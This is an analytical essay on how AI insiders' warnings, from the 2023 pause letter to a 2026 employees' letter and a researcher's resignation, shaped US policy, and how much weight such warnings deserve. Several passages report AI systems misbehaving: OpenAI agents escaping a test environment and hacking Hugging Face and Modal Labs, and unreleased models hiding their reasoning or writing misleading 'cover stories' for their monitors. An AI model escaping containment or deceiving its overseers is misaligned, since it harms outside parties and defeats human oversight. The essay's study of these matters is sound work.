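In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had argued for a government AGI project that would merge the leading companies' work. The commission had the same goal, but it wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with private AI, cloud and data-centre companies instead.

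That resemblance and the timing are the main evidence for his influence. But people had often compared AI to the Manhattan Project before, and a commission that exists to study competition with China might well have recommended a race without reading him.

Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat on a *New York Times* podcast in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

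*AI 2027* has two endings, and in the one where America keeps racing, AI kills nearly everyone. Vance had read it, but he gave the race as a reason why stopping might be impossible. Two months later the White House published a plan called *Winning the AI Race*. The law firm Skadden (2025) described the plan's methods as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export controls.

### Jobs

The influence of Amodei's jobs forecast is easier to trace. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. When announcing it, Hawley cited a projection by "experts" that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. These figures match Amodei's and are unusual enough to suggest that his forecast had reached Hawley, if only through the press.

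The idea of counting layoffs didn't come from the forecast, though. Job cuts were also in the news, since Amazon had announced the week before that it would cut 14,000 office jobs. The bill would not protect anyone's job, but its data would make forecasts like Amodei's easier to check.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published by AI company employees on 28 July 2026, asked for less than the 2023 letter had. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

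A copy of the list saved on launch day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). News reports give different totals because the number kept growing. In an early count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They were a small minority, but they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

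Politicians soon used the employees' warning. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg on 10 August, Sanders (2026), the left-wing senator from Vermont, quoted its statement that there was a "real risk" of AI development outrunning human control. But he described the tools the employees wanted as "a pause button" and told the companies to pause at once, which the employees had not requested. The politicians who led the drafting of three state AI laws stayed closer to the employees' request. In a statement of 4 September from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing development.

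The idea has since appeared in a draft federal law, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with pacing. The bill would let a testing centre in the Commerce Department limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research.

A security breach gave lawmakers another strong reason to act. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Altman later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But a lawmaker who had heard only about the breach would probably have thought first of stronger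 containment, or of making companies pay for the damage. Limiting the speed of progress is a more unusual response, and the employees had asked for tools to do that. Anthropic also deserves some credit, because a month before the letter it had published research that pointed to the need for such tools.

| Warning | Response | Did officials cite it? | Did they take up its idea? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
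| Pause letter, 2023 | Calls for a summit | Yes | No, nobody paused | Strong |
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | Bletchley summit | Yes, word for word | Partly | Strong |
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | Biden's executive order | Little evidence | Only the general concern | Strong |
| *Situational Awareness* | Commission's AGI programme | Little evidence | Yes, in outline | Strong |
| *AI 2027* | Vance's remarks | Yes | No, policy favoured racing | No measure to explain |
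| Amodei on jobs | Bill on reporting layoffs | His figures, without his name | Only the general concern | Strong |
| Employees' letter, 2026 | SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, by Sanders and others | Yes | Strong |

No warning does well in every column. The employees' letter comes closest, but its main result so far is a draft.

### Autumn 2026

*'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September. That was five days before Coxon's thread, so the thread can't have caused the plan, although Sanders used it to promote the plan. Lichtenberg describes the political response to Coxon as faster and more bipartisan than the response to earlier resignations. The table shows what followed and how much legal force it had.

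| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 September | Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell"; in Britain, a former Treasury minister calls for a treaty and a Labour MP for a ban on "out-of-control" model development | None |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | None |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar release their bill | None unless Congress passes it |
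| 29 September | Six AI companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI | None on companies |
| 15 October | The task force adopts its charter and commissions a report | None on companies |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails", if they don't leave America far behind China | None |
| 19 November | Trump tells foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" | None |
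| 19 November | Three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act | None unless Congress passes it |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord | Voluntary |

Trump's remarks come from the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* and Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (all 2026).

On 9 September Common Dreams quoted a critic who pointed out that the Senate committee responsible for technology, which Cruz chairs, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. A week after the thread, Stanciuc (2026) counted three Senate proposals, none with a timetable for a vote, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

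The ban would go much further than the other proposals. It would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety rules, and some violations could carry 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

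Coxon probably did not persuade Trump, who made the "hoax" remark six days later. Yet two weeks after that remark, Trump had the companies sign a safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the signatures as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

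Amodei may have influenced the accord's wording. In an essay that September, he had proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that the accord advocated similar steps, though he is not a neutral judge of his own influence.

The accord at least gained deadlines, with the companies agreeing to hire an external auditor and form a safety monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force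 starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

Binding rules exist elsewhere. The three state laws had already been enacted when Coxon resigned. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, under a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021, before any of the viral warnings. In Washington, the most forceful act of the year, the June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models, also came before the employees' letter and Coxon's thread.

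By early December, Congress had passed none of its three serious bills on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before release |
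| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

In June, Representative Lori Trahan co-wrote a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. None of the December bills, including Trahan's revised one, would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift is real, but four things happened between Trahan's two versions: OpenAI's breach, the employees' letter, Coxon's thread and an election that gave Democrats control of Congress from January.

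### Rival causes

Lawmakers' stated reasons for acting are some evidence of what moved them. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline, Representative Sara Jacobs talked about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Representative Don Beyer mentioned "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Representative Celeste Maloy mentioned neither incidents nor warnings and argued that companies should show they had "done their homework". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes all three statements. Sanders's August letter also began with incidents, including AI-designed viruses, before turning to the employees.

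Incidents therefore probably did more than warnings to make lawmakers act in 2026. Their effects are hard to separate, because the breach made the warnings more believable, and the warnings gave people a reason to see the breach as the start of something worse. Coxon himself cited the incidents as a reason American companies might now agree to pace their work.

Officials also had their own view of what AI could do in cyberattacks. Sanders quoted the head of the CIA as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The head of the CIA has access to intelligence reports and didn't need a post on X to reach that conclusion.

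Opposition to data centres had more concrete results than any of the warnings. Lichtenberg cites a tally of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction that summer. But anger about electricity bills can't explain why members of Congress want evaluators inside AI companies. That anger may have made them more willing to oppose the industry, while the incidents and warnings shaped what they proposed.

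Other forces worked against regulation. Common Dreams reports that the industry spent heavily on lobbying and election campaigns to prevent stronger rules, and Trump made his support for guardrails conditional on keeping up with China. The lack of a federal law therefore doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, since they may have persuaded some lawmakers, but too few to pass one.

### Did the warnings feed a race?

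Someone who believes superintelligence is a few years away can conclude either that everyone should slow down or that their own side must get there first. The table gives invented scores for how well one country does, where higher is better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). Yet both would prefer slowing down together (3 each) to racing together (2 each).

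A warning can change the scores in two ways. If it convinces leaders that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world, the score for winning alone rises from 4 to perhaps 10 and the score for losing falls from 1 to perhaps −5, so racing looks even better. If it convinces them that a race will end in disaster for both countries, the score for both racing might fall from 2 to −10. A country would then do better to slow down if its rival races, but it would still gain by racing if its rival slows down. Many of the warnings make both claims, and leaders can act on whichever they find more convincing.

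With their letter, the employees tried to change the choice the two countries faced. If each country could verify whether the other was slowing down, and would slow down only if the other did, they would be choosing between 3 and 2.

Some of the evidence fits the charge that warnings encouraged racing. Aschenbrenner argued openly for an American lead, and Vance responded to *AI 2027* by worrying about China. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Coxon told Axios that inside Anthropic there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. His former colleague Samuel Marks gave a similar account of why people who fear AI keep building it.

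But American leaders wanted to beat China at AI well before these texts appeared. In 2021 a national commission urged the country to win that competition, and in October 2022 the government first restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The warnings probably strengthened an argument that already had powerful supporters. Their influence has not all been towards competition, though. In September 2026 the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards the international cooperation that the employees wanted.

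### Distorted or too late?

People who think the warnings distorted policy disagree about how. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would favour it over smaller companies. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), the programmer O'Callahan, who signed the employees' letter, replied to accusations of this kind that every signatory he knew was sincere. That is believable, but a sincere person can still support a rule that helps their employer. A better reply to Sacks is that no such federal law exists, so the companies have not yet gained much protection through fear.

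Other critics worry that the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers raised this objection when the 2023 pause letter appeared. Politicians do have limited time, and the Bletchley summit concentrated on extreme risks. In Congress, though, the two kinds of concern have not clearly competed, since Hawley has sponsored bills on both layoffs and AI safety.

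The opposite complaint is that the warnings came too late or were too mild. After Coxon resigned, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the only protections in the United States were voluntary, and asked why Congress wasn't listening. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the employees' letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the chance that AI would destroy civilisation.

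The bills' timing supports this complaint. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, after the date by which the *AI 2027* team now expects AI to surpass the best human researchers. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, though the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

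Companies can act sooner than Congress, and Anthropic has. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, according to Parekh's AI newsletter (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Some warnings did not reach lawmakers in time because they stayed inside the companies. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

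## How much weight should an insider's warning carry?

Members of Congress who vote on AI bills can rarely check an insider's claims themselves, and neither can a parent who reads a viral essay about the end of office work. Both have to decide how much to trust the author.

### What insiders know

Employees of AI companies use new models before the public does, and some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic described one called Model 2, which its staff were using heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that other unreleased models carried out the attack on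 Hugging Face.

Insiders also hear what their colleagues say in private. Coxon wrote that executives were more frightened than they admitted. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, then joined Samuel Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate", paddo reports. Mowshowitz called the wave of replies a preference cascade, in which people voice a private opinion once they see that others share it. If he is right, colleagues' silence after earlier resignations didn't mean they disagreed.

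In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) regrets having dismissed people who warned about AI. After attending a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, he wrote that they were giving too much attention to speculative dangers from AI. He now thinks he was wrong to assume that mainstream institutions would notice if AI were about to transform the world, and to treat any argument that required several leaps of imagination as frivolous. He recommends engaging sceptically with this group's wilder predictions instead of dismissing them.

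By Matthews's own account, though, the people he dismissed shared only a willingness to believe that AI might matter enormously, not a particular forecast. They were right, but that is much easier to get right than a date for superintelligence or an unemployment rate. Matthews still doesn't expect the economy to grow by 30% a year.

Insiders know most about what AI can do now and how worried their colleagues are, but their work teaches them much less about how firms hire or who is liable for a mistake, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed. At a Stanford event in November 2026, the head of the university's computer science department asked Coxon whether AI companies could measure, before releasing a model, how much unemployment it would cause. Coxon said this was hard to do and suggested releasing models gradually (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development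 slowdown*).

### What each author stood to gain

People can gain money, an audience or the respect of their peers by raising an alarm. The alarm may still be true, but they might have raised it even if it were false.

Shumer told readers at the start of his essay that he runs an AI startup and invests in the field. He also advised them to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT or Claude, and to follow him on X to learn which model was best. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes the editor Jeffrey Bilbro, who complained that Shumer had a "vested interest in spreading AI hype".

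A dispute from 2024 is a better reason for caution. That September Shumer released Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and called it "the world's top open-source model". VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found it did no better than Meta's older Llama 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and significantly worse than Llama 3.1. Shumer blamed a faulty upload. Some users accused him of fraud, and others suspected that the model was really Anthropic's Claude. He apologised and said he had got ahead of himself, but VentureBeat (2024) pointed out that he had not explained the gap between his claims and the test results. He also had not mentioned at the release that he had invested in Glaive, the startup that supplied the training data.

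About a month later Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published the data and testing code. He denied using Claude and said a bug had inflated some of the scores. In his new tests the score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, while the MMLU score rose slightly, according to VentureBeat (2024). Chaudhary admitted they should not have launched the model without testing it. The published evidence shows haste rather than fraud, though some researchers remained unconvinced.

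In 2024 and again in 2026, Shumer announced astonishing results before anyone else could check them, so a careful reader in February 2026 had good reason to ask for records. His account of his own work may well be accurate, because other engineers have since described similar experiences with newer models.

Aschenbrenner had far more money at stake. He turned his essay into a hedge fund's strategy, and by March 2026 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. The fund later passed $20 billion, with Anthropic among its largest holdings, according to Barchart (2026). People who believed his forecasts might invest in the fund or bid up the shares it already owned.

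A large bet is also a sign of sincerity, because the bettor loses money if the forecast is wrong. Aschenbrenner lost money because his fund had borrowed heavily to buy shares, not because AI had stopped improving. When chip stocks fell in July 2026, the fund's lenders demanded cash. It sold its leveraged positions to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, and its assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion within weeks, as Son (2026) reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) puts the loss for the quarter at 65% after fees.

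Borrowing explains how someone can be right about a technology and still lose most of a fund. Suppose a fund holds $4 of shares for every $1 of its own money. If the shares fall by 10%, it loses 40% of its money, and if they fall by 25%, it loses everything, even if they recover a month later. Aschenbrenner had forecast the boom in AI spending well but misjudged how markets would behave during it. By August he had reportedly returned with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*).

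Amodei has commercial reasons both to issue warnings and to avoid them. Telling employers that AI could do the work of half their junior office staff is close to a sales pitch. But when he said in September that he mostly agreed with Coxon, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and talk of extinction could frighten investors or invite regulation. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both leading companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not too dangerous. Nolan notes that companies must disclose serious risks to investors before going public, so some warnings are not voluntary.

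Anthropic's actions are easier to interpret than Amodei's words, though they are also mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet, and filed to go public in the same two weeks. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security, which can mean losing ground to competitors. Holding back Model 2 was less of a sacrifice, because Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release.

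Coxon has the clearest claim to have given up money to speak out. Anthropic's employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, which would make his stay shorter, but either way he left without any Anthropic shares. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, which he criticised just as publicly. But he gained a huge audience, and he can probably find another well-paid job.

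Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but not that Anthropic had done anything wrong. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race might lead it to do later.

People can also profit from reassuring the public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. He backed out after a public backlash, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. At Stanford, Coxon accused David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, of saying only what helps their share prices. Anyone who discounts warnings because of the speaker's interests should discount the industry's reassurances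 for the same reason.

### Cheap and costly warnings

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the cost to the speaker matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will soon cause mass unemployment, and then an insider warns that it will. Let *a* be the chance that the insider would give this warning if it were true, and *b* the chance that they would give it if it were false. The reader's new belief should be

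belief after the warning = 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*)

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any real person.

| Kind of warning | *a* (if true) | *b* (if false) | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap: the author benefits either way | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Costly: the author gives up something valuable | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Costly, but the author's workplace breeds alarm | 50% | 40% | 12% |

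Warnings that put the author's job at risk are rarer even when the danger is real, because many people who see the danger would rather keep their jobs. The second warning, which carries that risk, is still more persuasive than the first. Its author is five times as likely to give it when it is true as when it is false, compared with one and a half times for the first.

The third row shows the limit of this reasoning. The prospect of a large personal loss deters people who don't believe their own warnings, but not people who are sincerely mistaken. Nathan Lambert argued that working at the leading AI companies distorts employees' judgement. If he is right, many of them would give warnings whether or not the danger was real, and even a painful resignation should barely change a reader's mind.

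### One resignation or many

The size of the workforce matters too. Suppose 1,000 employees each have a 1% chance of quitting in alarm, whatever the truth about AI. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The public will almost certainly see such a resignation even if there is no danger, so it learns almost nothing from seeing one.

The Bayes' rule calculation for a costly warning therefore works for a person the reader had picked in advance. If the reader instead hears from whichever employee happens to quit, *a* and *b* are both close to 100%, and the reader's belief stays at about 10%.

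The number of resignations is more informative than any single resignation. If real danger raised each person's chance of quitting to 3%, about 30 people would leave instead of about 10. Someone who watches one television interview can't tell these situations apart without counting the other departures. The views of people who stay are useful for the same reason. In an early count, about a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed the July letter, though it asked for much less than Coxon did.

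Mills offers a broader view than any single resignation, drawing on more than two dozen people who described the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

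Much of this describes tests that had already taken place, which insiders are well placed to report, and the company statements Mills quotes don't contradict it. Mills did not name the sources, so they gained no fame by talking. But two dozen people are a tiny share of the two companies' thousands of employees, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Employees who talk to reporters about danger are probably more worried than those who don't, and "many employees" could mean 5% or 60%. An anonymous survey of all staff would give a better estimate. Anthropic has asked its employees when AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery, so it could also ask them whether they think its next model is safe.

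### Is a 20% chance enough?

Shumer defended his essay by saying that even if it had only a 20% chance of coming true, people "deserve to know and have time to prepare", according to Briefly. He had been thinking of his father, a lawyer a few years from retirement who hoped to finish his career before the change arrived.

For some decisions, a 20% chance that a warning is true is more than enough reason to prepare. People insure their homes against fires that are far less likely than that. Whether the chance is high enough depends on how much people save by preparing if the warning is true, and how much they lose by preparing if it is false. The sums in this example are invented.

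| Preparation | Saving if true | Cost if false | Average result at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting off a large loan | $10,000 | $500 | $1,600 gain |
| Abandoning professional training | $100,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 loss |

The trainee should leave only if the warning is more than two-thirds likely to be true.

Much of Shumer's advice carries little risk for those who follow it. He told readers to build up savings, be careful about new debt and spend an hour a day experimenting with AI. His advice about children could be riskier to follow. He wrote that the usual path through a good college to a stable profession "points directly at the roles that are most exposed".

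A warning about a 20% chance should also state the chance as 20%, but Shumer gave no such figure in his essay. He wrote that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term. A trainee who believed that would have put the chance close to 100% and might have quit.

If authors issue a warning whenever they see a 20% chance of disaster, four in five warnings will be false alarms even if they judge the odds perfectly. Five independent warnings would all prove false about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Readers who know the odds can accept that, but readers who were told to expect disaster will feel misled and may ignore a later warning based on better evidence. The day after Shumer posted his essay, Creative Collaboration's *The AI industry has a big Chicken Little problem* (2026) compared the industry to the chick in the fable who thinks the sky is falling. Chilson and Frazier add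 that frightened people become defensive and miss opportunities.

Ignoring a true warning can do far more harm than heeding a false one. A family can recover from a year of unnecessary saving, but extinction is permanent, which is the best reason to take Coxon and Hubinger seriously even if the danger is unlikely. High stakes don't show which precaution to take, though. At Stanford, Coxon proposed that governments cap training at 5% of AI computing power and monitor chips to enforce the limit. Such a cap would delay useful products, but governments could lift it if the danger turned out to be small. He also told Grayson that people need to "start publicly freaking out more", which would help only if it led governments to adopt something like the cap.

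### The fall in computer science enrolment

Enrolment in US computer science programmes has fallen, and warnings that AI will take over programming may have put some students off. Those students may already have been harmed by a false alarm, or have avoided a real danger.

Warnings are only one possible cause. Employers had cut back on hiring young people in occupations exposed to AI before Shumer wrote his essay, and students could have learned that from friends looking for work. Visa rules may also have kept some foreign students away.

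It is too early to say whether students who avoided the subject made a mistake. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030, about when the period in Amodei's jobs forecast ends. Students who chose another subject will have been wise if AI has taken over programming by then, but employers may run short of programmers if it hasn't.

Coxon said at Stanford that students with technical skills had about a year to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself. That forecast can be checked in November 2027, but he gave no probability for it. A student who leaves a degree early because of it may find it hard to return.

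### Questions for the next warning

A reader who comes across another viral warning can ask:

- Which parts has the author seen happen, and which are predictions? An engineer may know that a model cheats on tests without knowing what it will do to accountants.
- Would the author have written this even if it were false? Shares, customers and followers are reasons to suspect so, and so is a workplace where everyone already agrees.
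- How many colleagues agree, including those who stayed, and who chose the ones the public hears from?
- What exactly will happen, by when, and how likely does the author think it is? If the text gives no probability, the author may have offered one in a later interview.
- What would it cost to act on the warning if it is wrong, and to ignore it if it is right?
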